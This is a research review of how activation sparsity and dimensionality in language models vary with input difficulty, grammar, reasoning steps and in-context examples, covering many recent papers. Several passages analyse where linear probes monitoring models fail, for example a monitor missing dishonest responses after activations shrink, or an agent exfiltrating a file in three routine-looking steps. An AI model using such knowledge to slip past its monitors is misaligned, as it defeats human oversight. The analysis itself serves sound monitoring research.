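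The proposed explanation is that a model learns to represent familiar inputs densely. Early in training, the network discards noise and relies on a few useful features, so its vectors become sparser. Later, it spreads information about well-learned patterns over more coordinates. This second phase doesn't spread out the vector for an unfamiliar input, which stays closer to the sparse default.

They support this with a mathematical argument about $N$, the average absolute value of a coordinate over the training set. Leaving out a smoothing term, it changes during training as

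$$\frac{dN}{dt} = -D - C + R.$$

Here $C$ is the shrinkage caused by weight decay, which constantly pulls the network's parameters toward zero. $D$ is the effect of the training errors, and $R$ is a remainder. Early in training, the output layer is too weak for $D$ to matter much, so weight decay dominates and $N$ falls. If the errors later increase the active coordinates enough, $-D$ outweighs $C$ and $N$ rises.

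This argument doesn't prove the main claim, because it concerns an average over the training set and doesn't show that a familiar input ends up with a denser vector than an unfamiliar one. In the proof, the later rise even comes from examples the model still gets wrong. Also, the small models trained to illustrate the process used no weight decay, so $C$ can't be what made their vectors sparser early in training.

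### Toy models trained from scratch

Those small models learned facts about an artificial network of entities, such as "entity 1 has relation 5 to entity 2". Logical rules connect the facts. For example, if relation 1 holds from x to y and relation 2 from y to z, then relation 3 holds from x to z. Jin and colleagues tested each model on facts from the training set, new facts that follow from rules of three or more steps, and new facts that follow from rules of one or two steps. The facts that follow from the short rules were the hardest, because those rules apply so often that one question can have several valid answers.

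The table gives top-10% energy, in per cent, at the last training point they report for each model.

| Parameters | Training facts (easy) | Long rules (medium) | Short rules (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 42.12 | 42.00 | 42.34 |
| 40 million | 41.98 | 41.98 | 42.15 |
| 170 million | 43.56 | 43.52 | 43.69 |
| 1.34 billion | 45.67 | 45.86 | 46.22 |

Only the largest model shows an increase both from easy to medium facts and from medium to hard ones, totaling 0.55 percentage points. A thousand extra training steps had a larger effect, lowering the energy on the easy facts by 0.77 points. In the smaller models, the hard facts are also the sparsest, but by at most 0.22 points, and the medium facts are no sparser than the easy ones.

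The paper attributes the missing trend in the smaller models to limited capacity and training. That explanation doesn't fit the 170-million-parameter model well, because its accuracy on the three groups (81%, 58% and 37%) was almost the same as the largest model's (81%, 63% and 38%). The toy experiment shows that the pattern can arise without instruction tuning or human-written text, but this result is based on one model and a very small difference.

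### Could a few very large coordinates produce the trend?

Top-k energy would also rise if a few coordinates were always large and the rest of the vector became weaker. Language models do have such coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found some activations 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They are unlikely to be the cause here, because *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such outliers diminish in the final layers.

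Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) offer a better candidate in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*. They ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through eight models and looked for last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of the inputs. Each model had between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand. In five of the eight models, these coordinates make common words such as "the" more likely regardless of context, and the other coordinates have to counteract them when a rarer word fits better. Most of the models have many more such coordinates in the last layer, where the sparsity trend appears, than in earlier layers.

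The mango results fit this explanation. If a few outlier coordinates hold 41% of the squared length and the rest of the vector is noise, the top-5% energy would be about 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.28 = 0.58, and the top-10% energy about 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.67. The measured values after the related fact were 0.57 and 0.67. If the outliers hold 67%, the same calculation gives 0.76 and 0.82, which match the values after the stray word. The ℓ1 norm fell by 27% between these two prompts. A few large coordinates contribute little to that norm, so the ordinary coordinates did become weaker.

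Other uneven distributions could produce the same numbers, so they don't prove the outlier explanation. Removing the outlier coordinates and recomputing top-k energy would test it directly. If the trend disappeared, "sparser" would mean only that the context-dependent part of the vector is weaker on unfamiliar inputs, not that the model has concentrated its computation in a few specialised coordinates. The toy models must be a different case, because their top-10% energies of 42% to 46% are close to the 44% of pure noise, which leaves little room for outliers.

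A sparser final vector also doesn't mean the model did less computation. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated what share of a network's computation is needed to reproduce its next-word prediction. Across ten models, that share was larger for inputs that left the model more uncertain. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses "sparse" in another sense, to mean that few activations inside the layers are nonzero. In a model trained to be sparse in this way, more informative tokens activated more units.

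### How sparser vectors can span more dimensions

Masoomi and colleagues also used MATH-500 and a 7B Qwen2.5 model, and found higher effective dimension on harder problems. This is compatible with the top-k energy result because top-k energy describes one vector before the answer begins, while effective dimension describes how hundreds of vectors vary as the model writes.

Two invented responses of four tokens each, in a space of four coordinates, show that these can move in opposite directions:

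| Response | Activations | Energy in the largest coordinate of each vector | Dimensions spanned by the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | (2, 2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3, 3), (4, 4, 4, 4), (5, 5, 5, 5) | 25% | 1 |
| Hard | (8, 0, 0, 0), (0, 8, 0, 0), (0, 0, 8, 0), (0, 0, 0, 8) | 100% | 3 |

The four vectors in the easy response are all as dense as possible, but they lie on one line. In the hard response, each vector has a single nonzero coordinate, in a different position each time, so the path has three equally strong components.

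The measures also respond differently to outliers. A coordinate that is always 50 can dominate the energy of every vector, but it adds nothing to the covariance, which depends only on differences from the average. Only top-k energy depends on the choice of coordinate axes. Rotating the vector (5, 0) by 45° gives about (3.5, 3.5), which lowers the largest coordinate's share of the energy from 100% to 50%.

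Masoomi and colleagues also measured paths at a different layer, three quarters of the way through the network, whereas the sparsity trend is clearest at the very end. *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) starts from the idea that activations along a response vary along only a few directions when the text is coherent and spread out when the model is uncertain. That would fit a rise in dimension on hard problems, although Gjølbye and colleagues found that much of the apparent rise comes from longer answers.

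### What a probe would notice

The effect on a linear probe depends on which coordinates weaken, and top-k energy doesn't measure that. If outliers stay constant and every other coordinate shrinks by the same proportion, the probe still ranks hard examples correctly because the scores of both classes shrink together, but a fixed threshold could fail. If dishonest responses score 10 on familiar inputs and the threshold is 8, shrinking the scores by 27% brings them to 7.3, and the monitor misses them all. It would be worse if the weakened coordinates were mainly those the probe relies on, because the two classes could overlap.

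The trend toward sparsity on harder questions is weak or reversed in the middle layers, so it should hardly affect a probe there. Deployed probes have trouble with long inputs, but sparsity in the last layer is not an established cause.

More dimensions along the response would instead cause problems for a monitor while the model is writing. If the added variation overlaps with the probe's direction, scores fluctuate more from token to token. A monitor that flags a response whenever any token passes the threshold would then produce more false alarms on hard problems, even if the score at the end of the prompt is normal.

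For ordinary differences in difficulty, sparsity is too noisy to warn developers that an input is unfamiliar and that a probe's score deserves less trust. It ranks pairs of DeepMath problems by difficulty correctly only 54% to 59% of the time. Jin and colleagues used sparsity to choose worked examples for a prompt, matching the examples' sparsity to the question's. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.6% on MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for an existing method of choosing examples, a difference of seven problems out of 500. The large jump in sparsity after the stray word suggests that sparsity may detect malformed prompts better than hard ones.

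## Many inputs at once: complex sentences and written-out reasoning

For a monitor with one fixed direction, the variation between inputs matters most. Several studies have measured this variation in activations from thousands of texts. Much of this work uses ordinary sentences, whose grammar researchers can make more complex without making the sentences longer. This is a cleaner test than using mathematics problems, because harder problems also draw longer answers.

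For *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues generated 17-word sentences from a template with twelve open slots, such as a nationality, a job and an animal, each with 50 possible words. In the most complex set, every slot varied independently, giving twelve free choices per sentence. In the other sets, they tied neighbouring slots together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices. Individual words were equally common in all the sets. They ran the sentences through Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and computed the intrinsic dimension and the effective dimension at 99%.

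Both counts rose with the number of free choices. In trained Pythia models, the intrinsic dimension was about 25 higher with twelve choices than with three. This increase is much larger than the nine extra choices, probably because describing which of 50 words fills a slot takes more than one number.

When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, intrinsic dimension fell sharply and effective dimension rose. They conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects the meaning a model extracts and effective dimension reflects the surface variety of the text. To check this, they compressed each set of sentences with gzip, a standard file-compression program that does not take meaning into account. In seven of the nine models, the size of the compressed file had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 1.0 with effective dimension. It had no significant correlation with intrinsic dimension in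 any model.

The intrinsic dimension was in the tens in models of every size, while the effective dimension was in the thousands in the larger models and grew in proportion to model width. The effective dimension, which is the relevant count for a linear probe, was higher for scrambled word lists than for real sentences, so a high value is not evidence that a model is doing anything sophisticated.

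### Nested sentences

In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the structure of sentences while keeping nearly all the words. In one comparison, the sentences differed only in whether "and" or "that" joined the clauses. "Quinn is rejoicing and the driver is faltering" puts two clauses side by side, while "Quinn is rejoicing that the driver is faltering" nests one inside the other. They made 50,000 such pairs and estimated the intrinsic dimension at the last token in six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

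With four clauses, nested sentences had a clearly higher dimension than flat ones in all six models, from around the middle layers onward. The gap was smaller with three clauses and almost absent with two. Length can't explain the gap, since the paired sentences have the same number of words. The extra structure also seems to affect the models' output. When the researchers removed one layer at a time, the predicted next word tended to change more often for nested sentences than for flat ones.

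A second comparison shows that a harder sentence does not always have a higher dimension. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" is harder for people to process than "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting", because another clause separates the subject from its verb. It is also harder for the models, which assign its words lower probabilities. Its dimension was higher in the early layers, but in the later layers the difference disappeared, and in four of the six models it reversed.

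Baroni and colleagues suggest that this depends on where the last word sits, because the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause and the harder one doesn't. If so, the dimension in later layers reflects the structure around the token being measured more than the difficulty of the whole sentence. A third comparison, between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, showed only a slight difference. Across all their material, the peak dimension mostly rose with text length and was much higher for 100-word passages than for sentences of 8 to 18 words.

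### Where in the network the dimension peaks

The gap between nested and flat sentences opens at about the depth where intrinsic dimension peaks for ordinary text. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) studied this peak in five 32-layer models, using 20-word excerpts from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. In four models, the intrinsic dimension rose at around layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Even at the peak, the estimated dimension was in the tens, compared with a width of 4,096.

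The peak comes from what the models learned. It was absent in untrained models and grew during training. The dimension stayed low in every layer when the text was shuffled. At the peak, the excerpts closest to each other were no longer the ones that had been closest in the first layer, which suggests the model had begun to group texts by something more abstract than their wording.

Simple monitors also start to work at these layers. Cheng and colleagues trained linear classifiers at each layer to detect toxic comments and to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers performed poorly in the layers before dimension peaked and became usable at about the peak. So a high dimension does not by itself make activations hard for a linear classifier to read. However, this result compares different layers, so it doesn't show what happens at a single layer when the inputs get harder.

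In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for the same pattern in 28 open models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension mostly fell between 5 and 37, in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. The rise and fall was clearest in the vector that each layer's token-by-token network adds to the residual stream. The dimension changed more gradually in the residual stream itself, which most monitors read.

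They also converted each layer's activation directly into a prediction, to see when the model settled on an answer. On many tasks, accuracy jumped just after the peak. They treat this as a correlation, not proof that compression produces the decision. Dimension was a poor predictor of a model's accuracy. In the Llama family, a lower dimension in the last layer correlated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the correlation varied widely between datasets, and the correlation disappeared when they included every model that beat the baseline.

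### Splitting a hard task into easy steps

A hard problem may not require complex activations if the model can write out its reasoning. A person who can't multiply 47 by 86 in their head can do it on paper, one easy operation at a time. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) turns this intuition into a formula by treating each answer as a choice from a list of options.

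Suppose a model learns from $D$ examples to choose among $m$ options, and its inputs have $d$ dimensions. They argue that its error is at most proportional to

$$m^{2/d} D^{-1/d}.$$

More options increase the error in two ways, each by a factor of $m^{1/d}$. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new input is farther from the nearest relevant example. The options are also closer together, so the model's output has to change faster from one input to the next.

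If the model answers directly, it has to choose among all $N$ possible answers at once. If it writes $n$ steps with $m_1, \dots, m_n$ options, the product of those numbers is $N$, but the errors only add up. With the shared factors left out, the two bounds are

$$\text{direct: } N^{2/d} \qquad\qquad \text{in steps: } \sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d}.$$

With $d = 4$ and 4,096 possible answers, the bound is 64 for a direct answer but only about 11 for four steps with eight options each. It rises to about 17 for twelve steps with two options each, so a task can be split too finely. The bound is lowest with $e^{d/2}$ options per step, or about seven here.

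The benefit depends heavily on $d$. With $d = 20$, the same four steps would raise the bound from 2.3 to 4.9, and splitting would help only on tasks with more than about a million possible answers. Joshi and colleagues' estimates of 5 to 37 come from activations and may not be the right values for $d$, but small steps would be a poor strategy at many of them. The formula is more useful for explaining why steps can help than for predicting how many a real model needs.

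### What stays constant along a written solution

The argument assumes that $d$ is about the same at every step, and Nadgir and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B. They gave the model 4,407 GSM8K problems with human-written solutions and recorded its scores for every possible next token at each position in the text. These scores are computed directly from the last layer's activation. For each position, they counted the principal components needed to capture 80% of the variance in the scores.

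The count stayed roughly constant throughout the solutions. Four other ways of estimating dimension, including TwoNN, gave the same result. The count was also similar when the researchers told the model to output only the answer and measured the first token it produced.

The entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how widely they spread over possible next tokens, was much lower along the written solutions than when the model had to answer immediately. For immediate answers, it was about the same as for the next word of an ordinary Wikipedia article. Written steps therefore leave fewer plausible options for each token, but the activations behind those predictions have about as many dimensions as they do without written steps.

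The experiment is limited evidence about hard tasks. The model was reading correct solutions written by people, so its activations may differ from those it produces when it writes its own reasoning and makes mistakes. GSM8K also contains only school problems. Finding that dimension does not grow with the length of a solution doesn't show that it won't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

Ma and colleagues, who found fewer than ten intrinsic dimensions along many single responses, compared this figure with the model's vocabulary embeddings, the vectors it assigns to tokens before it processes any context. The embeddings' estimated dimension was close to the full width of the model, so the low figure during reasoning doesn't come from a lack of available dimensions. But the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the embedding table covers every token in the vocabulary, from Chinese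 characters to punctuation, while a response is about one question. A fairer comparison would use the embeddings of only the tokens in that response.

Ma and colleagues also varied the questions, starting with one type from a general-knowledge test and adding twelve more, one type at a time. The estimated dimension grew with each addition, but more slowly in models whose vocabulary embeddings had a higher dimension. A monitor that covers all of a company's traffic may therefore face more varied activations than one built for a single kind of task, even if no individual task is difficult.

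### Counting the parameters needed to learn a way of reasoning

"Intrinsic dimensionality" has another meaning in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Prasad and colleagues use it for the smallest number of parameters a model has to train to reach a set accuracy on a task. They trained models with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

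$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so a small $r$ means few new parameters. The researchers varied $r$ and the number of matrices they modified to find the smallest addition that reached the target.

The task was always GSM8K, but the solutions in the training data followed 14 strategies. Some gave only the answer, while others included ordinary explanations, programs, or explanations with irrelevant steps. Larger models wrote the solutions, and two small Gemma-3 models were trained on them. The table shows nine of the strategies. Accuracy is measured after training without a tight limit on parameters and averaged over the GSM8K test and five variants, such as versions with larger numbers or distracting sentences.

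| Strategy | Parameters needed, 4B model (millions) | Accuracy, 4B model | Parameters needed, 1B model (millions) | Accuracy, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, run by a computer | 1.49 | 46% | 1.03 | 12% |
| Program, traced by the model itself | 1.49 | 39% | 7.34 | 9% |
| Unrestricted explanation | 2.05 | 42% | 7.34 | 8% |
| Explanation with frequent checking | 2.05 | 44% | 7.34 | 11% |
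| Explanation in one or two sentences | 3.92 | 33% | 1.03 | 9% |
| Critical-thinking format | 104 | 38% | 31.45 | 9% |
| Equations only | 533 | 22% | 31.45 | 4% |
| Short explanation with four irrelevant steps | 2,730 | 21% | 31.45 | 3% |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7% | 119 | 2% |

Programs run by a computer tied for the lowest parameter count in both models and gave the highest accuracy on the five variants. Part of the reason may be that the computer does the arithmetic, so the model only has to learn to set up the problem. But that can't fully explain the low count in the 4B model, which needed no more parameters to learn to trace the programs itself.

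Across all 14 strategies, those with lower parameter counts tended to have higher accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.93 for the 4B model and 0.75 for the 1B model, compared with 0.31 and 0.24 when solution length was used instead of parameter count. The experiment's design partly explains this correlation. All the strategies had to reach the same training accuracy, so one that is easy to learn will need fewer parameters to get there and will probably also score better on similar test questions.

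The quality of the reasoning mattered. When the researchers replaced half of the short explanations with ones that led to wrong answers, the 4B model needed 2,730 million parameters instead of 3.92 million, and its accuracy fell from 33% to 21%.

Model size seemed to have opposite effects on good and bad strategies. The larger model learned unrestricted explanations with 2.05 million parameters, compared with 7.34 million for the smaller one, but needed 44 times as many to learn to give the answer alone. Prasad and colleagues conclude that larger models compress good reasoning better and have more difficulty fitting poor reasoning. The evidence is mixed, because the larger model needed more parameters than the smaller one for two of the better strategies, programs run by a computer and short explanations. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because the larger model had to reach 63.0%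 accuracy and the smaller one only 24.3%.

Written steps don't always make a task easier to learn. On a set of puzzles that included rotating coloured cubes and counting rectangles, the 4B model needed the fewest parameters when it learned to answer directly, and it was also most accurate that way.

A strategy that takes few new parameters to learn could still produce activations that spread over thousands of dimensions. So the experiment supports the idea that good written steps simplify a task, but it doesn't show that they simplify the activations a monitor reads.

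### Reading one step at a time

The dimension of the representations stays constant along GSM8K solutions, which suggests that late steps are no more complex than early ones. A probe that scores each written step separately could therefore work as well late in a response as early on, provided that what it detects is visible in a single step.

The dimensions themselves may still differ between early and late steps. Sun and colleagues found that each step number has its own region of activation space, which suggests that at least the location of the activations changes. Developers can guard against this by training the probe on steps from all parts of a response.

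Reading steps separately also causes more false alarms. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, a harmless response of 50 steps has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. To avoid this, the developer has to raise the threshold, which makes weak signals easier to miss, or combine the scores of several steps. Combining scores is also necessary when the steps are a problem only in combination. For example, an agent could copy a file, rename it and upload it in three steps that each look routine.

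When a model reasons without writing out its steps, as newer models increasingly do, it has to carry out the chain of reasoning across its layers, often at a single token. A probe at layer 20 may then miss an intermediate result that the model used at layer 12 and did not keep. Reading several layers would help, but this usually means training a separate probe for each one.

It isn't clear whether activations also become more complex in this case. Nadgir and colleagues found a similar dimension for direct answers and written solutions, but they measured the model's scores for the next token, which may not contain the intermediate results behind an answer. Joshi and colleagues examined the middle layers during unwritten reasoning, but didn't compare it with written reasoning on the same questions. Measuring the middle layers on the same hard problems, with and without written steps, would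 answer the question more directly.

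## In-context learning: how dimension changes with examples and with the task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. A model given "hot → cold, up → down, day →" continues with "night", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites.

Researchers can use such prompts to separate two possible causes of higher dimension. They can add examples of the same task, which usually makes the task easier, or choose a richer task, with more rules or more ways for inputs to differ, which is usually harder. If dimension rises in both cases, it can't be a simple measure of difficulty.

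### More examples of the same task

In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji varied only the number of examples. They prompted Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B with 0 to 20 examples from three question-answering datasets. For each number of examples, they built 5,000 prompts, each ending in a different question. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the last token's activations at every layer and averaged the estimates.

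The dimension tended to rise, with some fluctuation, until the prompts had about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. In five of the six combinations of model and dataset, it peaked where accuracy was at or near its highest. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3-8B's dimension peaked at five examples, about where its accuracy stopped improving.

The early rise may have little to do with learning. Janapati and Ji drew the examples at random for each prompt, so adding one example makes the prompts differ in their example as well as their question. With ten examples, the selection matters less because every prompt conveys much the same task. Giving all the prompts the same examples would show how much of the rise comes from the random selection.

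Janapati and Ji suggest that the later plateau occurs because extra examples help the model identify the task, which makes its activations for different questions more alike. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that many prompts shared examples, by repeating the experiment on larger datasets without reusing examples.

Good performance did not require a higher dimension. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, four models averaged 43% with ten in-context examples and 68% after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, yet the fine-tuned models' dimension stayed close to that of the original models without examples. This conflicts with an earlier study by Doimo and colleagues, which found a higher dimension in fine-tuned models than in models given in-context examples.

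### Why fewer dimensions can make labels easier to separate

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, measured the participation ratio instead of intrinsic dimension. They studied seven Llama and Gemma models on six classification datasets, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". In Llama2-70B, the participation ratio fell steadily as the number of examples rose from 4 to 24, and accuracy improved.

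Their explanation starts from how a model chooses between two labels. The output layer has a fixed vector for each word, $E_A$ and $E_B$, and the choice depends on which side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $E_A - E_B$ the final activation falls. So the output layer works like a linear probe that never changes. If $S(u)$ is the share of inputs that a boundary perpendicular to $u$ classifies correctly, then

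$$\text{accuracy} \le \max_u S(u).$$

The model reaches this limit if $E_A - E_B$ points along the best direction and no third word outscores both labels. Otherwise it can give wrong answers even when its activations separate the labels perfectly.

Yang and colleagues report an 80% difference in accuracy between prompts with eight examples and prompts with none, but new linear classifiers trained on the activations separated the labels almost equally well in both cases. The examples mainly aligned the direction that separates the labels with the output layer. Part of the accuracy gap probably arises because prompts without examples don't show which words to use as labels.

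Low dimension helps a classifier whose direction is slightly or badly wrong. Suppose the two labels sit at +3 and −3 along one direction, and normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 fills each of 91 other directions. The participation ratio is then 58. A classifier that points exactly along the label direction makes no errors, but one that is 75° off gets 21% wrong because it also picks up noise. If the noise variance shrinks to 0.1, the participation ratio falls to 4, and the classifier that is 75° off gets only 0.6% wrong.

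Yang and colleagues found a similar result in real activations. When the prompt contained examples, the participation ratio rose through the early layers and then fell. Just after the peak layer, they kept only the ten strongest directions of variation and applied the output layer directly, which raised accuracy by more than 10%.

This compression could help a probe for the answer, because the layers after the peak mostly kept directions related to the labels and filtered out others. For the same reason, a probe for something unrelated to the answer, such as the model's intentions, might lose its signal.

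### Examples also move the activations

Shifting the whole cloud of activations doesn't change any of the dimension counts. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) measured such a shift while models read random walks. Adding examples moved the activations almost perpendicular to the subspace that represents the world of the walk. That shift alone would barely affect a probe inside the subspace. However, the subspace also changed, and so did the performance of probes carried over from one setting to another.

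*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that in a grid-world task, longer contexts reorganised the representations in the middle and late layers but not in the early ones.

A probe that correctly identifies the task may be reading a representation that the model isn't using. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found information identifying the task throughout the context. But it found only a few key tokens whose representations could make the model perform the task when copied into a prompt without examples.

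### The concept-subspace account

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, offer a theory that treats the number of examples and the richness of the task separately. Each task is a linear rule $y = w \cdot x$, and the rules in a family of tasks differ in only $r$ ways:

$$w = U\beta,$$

where $U$ is a fixed matrix with $r$ perpendicular columns and $\beta$ holds the $r$ numbers that distinguish one task from another. The model only has to work out $\beta$, even if $x$ has thousands of coordinates. With $M$ examples, the error in its estimate $\hat\beta$ is, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

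$$\lVert \hat\beta - \beta \rVert \le K\,\frac{\sqrt{r + \log(a/\delta)}}{M},$$

where $K$ and $a$ are constants. More examples reduce the error without changing $r$, while a richer family of tasks has a larger $r$ and needs more examples.

The result assumes that the model performs a form of linear regression on normally distributed inputs with error-free labels. It also assumes that the $r$ relevant coordinates are uncorrelated, or nearly so, with the rest. If they are correlated, irrelevant coordinates affect the predictions.

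To test whether real models have such a subspace, Tang and colleagues used 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples per prompt. They found the directions in a late layer along which activations varied together with the output vectors of the correct answers, and kept enough to capture 98% of this shared variation. In Llama-3-8B this took 68 to 73 of 4,096 dimensions.

They then disrupted the examples, for instance by shuffling their labels, and copied parts of the activation from the intact prompt into the disrupted one.

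| Part copied from the intact prompt | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 32.5% |
| Concept subspace (73 or 45 dimensions) | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| All other dimensions | 40.0% | 21.0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 57.0% |

In Llama-3-8B, the concept subspace restored 79% of the accuracy lost to the disruption. Copying it from a prompt about a different relation made the model follow that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

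The subspace stayed between 68 and 74 dimensions from 2 to 12 examples, with no trend, which supports the theory's claim about the number of examples. The claim about richness is untested because no experiment varied only the number of concepts. One result seems to contradict it. The subspace had 92 dimensions when the model only had to infer whether to translate into French or Spanish, more than it had for the 34 relations. This may be because the method also picks up differences between the answer words, so its count is not an estimate of $r$.

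The dimensions outside the concept subspace also carry useful information. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues split the change in activation that the examples cause into the parts inside and outside this subspace, then added each part to prompts without examples. The outside part gave 39% accuracy when it came from one example and 58% when it came from twelve. The inside part gave 51% and about 66%. Reading only the concept subspace would miss some of what longer prompts contribute.

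The same subspace can also separate classes in tasks on very different subjects. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models three labelled images from each of three classes and asked them to classify a tenth image. The tasks came from ten datasets, including aircraft, food and satellite images. In Ministral 3 (3B), they found one subspace of about 10 dimensions, out of 3,072, that separated the classes in all ten datasets. Removing its top 15 directions cut the model's accuracy from 82.4% to 69.5%, while removing 128 random directions lowered it by only 1.9 points.

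By contrast, comparing the full activations at the token just before the label classified images little better than chance. The information the model used was in directions too weak to show up in overall similarity. Every task had three classes, though, so the experiment shows that varied subjects can share a few dimensions but doesn't test whether tasks with more classes would need more.

### What a single task vector can express

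Some methods try to compress a task even further, into one vector. Researchers record the activation at the last arrow of a prompt like "hot → cold, up → down, day →" and insert it at the arrow in "big →". The model often answers "small", even though the new prompt has no examples. The inserted activation is called a task vector.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example, blended from the original ones. They derive its limits in a simplified transformer with linear attention. Leaving out scaling, that model turns its examples $(x_i, y_i)$ into a matrix and multiplies it by the new input:

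$$W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat y = Wx.$$

With only one blended example, $W = y_{\text{tv}}\, x_{\text{tv}}^\top$. This matrix has rank one, so every output lies along $y_{\text{tv}}$.

Take the task of switching the case of a letter, and let lowercase "a" be (1, 0) and uppercase "A" be (0, 1). If the two examples "a → A" and "A → a" stay separate, their sum is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

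This matrix has rank two and switches the case correctly in both directions. Blending the examples with equal weights instead gives $x_{\text{tv}} = y_{\text{tv}} = (1, 1)$ and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now both "a" and "A" produce (1, 1), so the two cases tie. No other choice of rank-one weights would help, because if a rank-one matrix sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, both must lie along its single output direction. That means $y = cx$ and $x = cy$, so $c^2 = 1$ and the only options are $y = x$ and $y = -x$.

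Llama-7B failed in much the same way. With a task vector from ten examples, it converted lowercase to uppercase with 91% accuracy and uppercase to lowercase with 99%. When the task mixed both directions, accuracy fell to 55%, and the errors were usually the right letter in the wrong case. With the ten examples in the prompt instead, accuracy was 100%. Task vectors worked for copying letters (98%) and fairly well for antonyms (73%). Dong and colleagues treat these as the two exceptions, $y = x$ and $y = -x$. Other tasks are weaker evidence because the model also struggled with the full examples. On translation between English and French in both directions, it scored 54% with the examples and 35% with the task vector.

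All these tests used the same number of examples, so the failure came from the richer task. Using more vectors helped only a little. In Llama-13B, with four examples in the prompt, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without task vectors, 70.4% with one, and 72.5% with one at every arrow. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) found that a fixed vector can't reproduce the effect of examples, because that effect varies with the question. Vectors computed from the question worked better, especially when a small nonlinear network computed them.

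These limits concern what one vector can make a model do, and they don't carry over directly to probes. One direction may be enough for a monitor to detect that a model is switching the case of letters, even if one vector can't make the model do it.

### How much new information each hidden state adds

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure complexity without counting dimensions. They insert an extra layer that compresses each hidden state $h_t$ into a code $z_t$, and train a predictor to guess the code from the earlier ones. Their measure is the gap between the predictor's distribution $p$ and the distribution $q$ that the actual hidden state gives:

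$$L(t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})\big).$$

A high value means the hidden state contains information the earlier states did not predict. The value is averaged over tokens, so it does not automatically rise with text length, as effective dimension can.

Their richest tasks were small artificial languages. Each language is a set of states connected by arrows, and following the arrows at random produces a string of tokens. A language with $n$ states, $m$ arrows and $v$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ takes this many bits to describe:

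$$C = \log_2\binom{V}{v} + m\,(2\log_2 n + \log_2 v).$$

For example, a language with 4 states and 8 arrows that uses 4 of 10 possible tokens takes about 56 bits to describe. Doubling the states and arrows raises this to about 136 bits.

Herrmann and colleagues trained a small transformer on new languages, languages it could memorise, memorised strings and random tokens. The measure was high only for new languages, which the model had to work out from the prompt. Among 1,000 new languages, it correlated with description length (0.37) after they controlled for how hard the next token was to predict. This is fairly direct evidence that richer tasks require the model to build up more information.

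The link was much weaker for mathematics. When Llama 3.2 3B read written solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, the correlation with the problems' difficulty level was 0.079, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance left after the same control, compared with about 14% for the artificial languages. A problem that people find hard may still have a written solution that is easy to follow.

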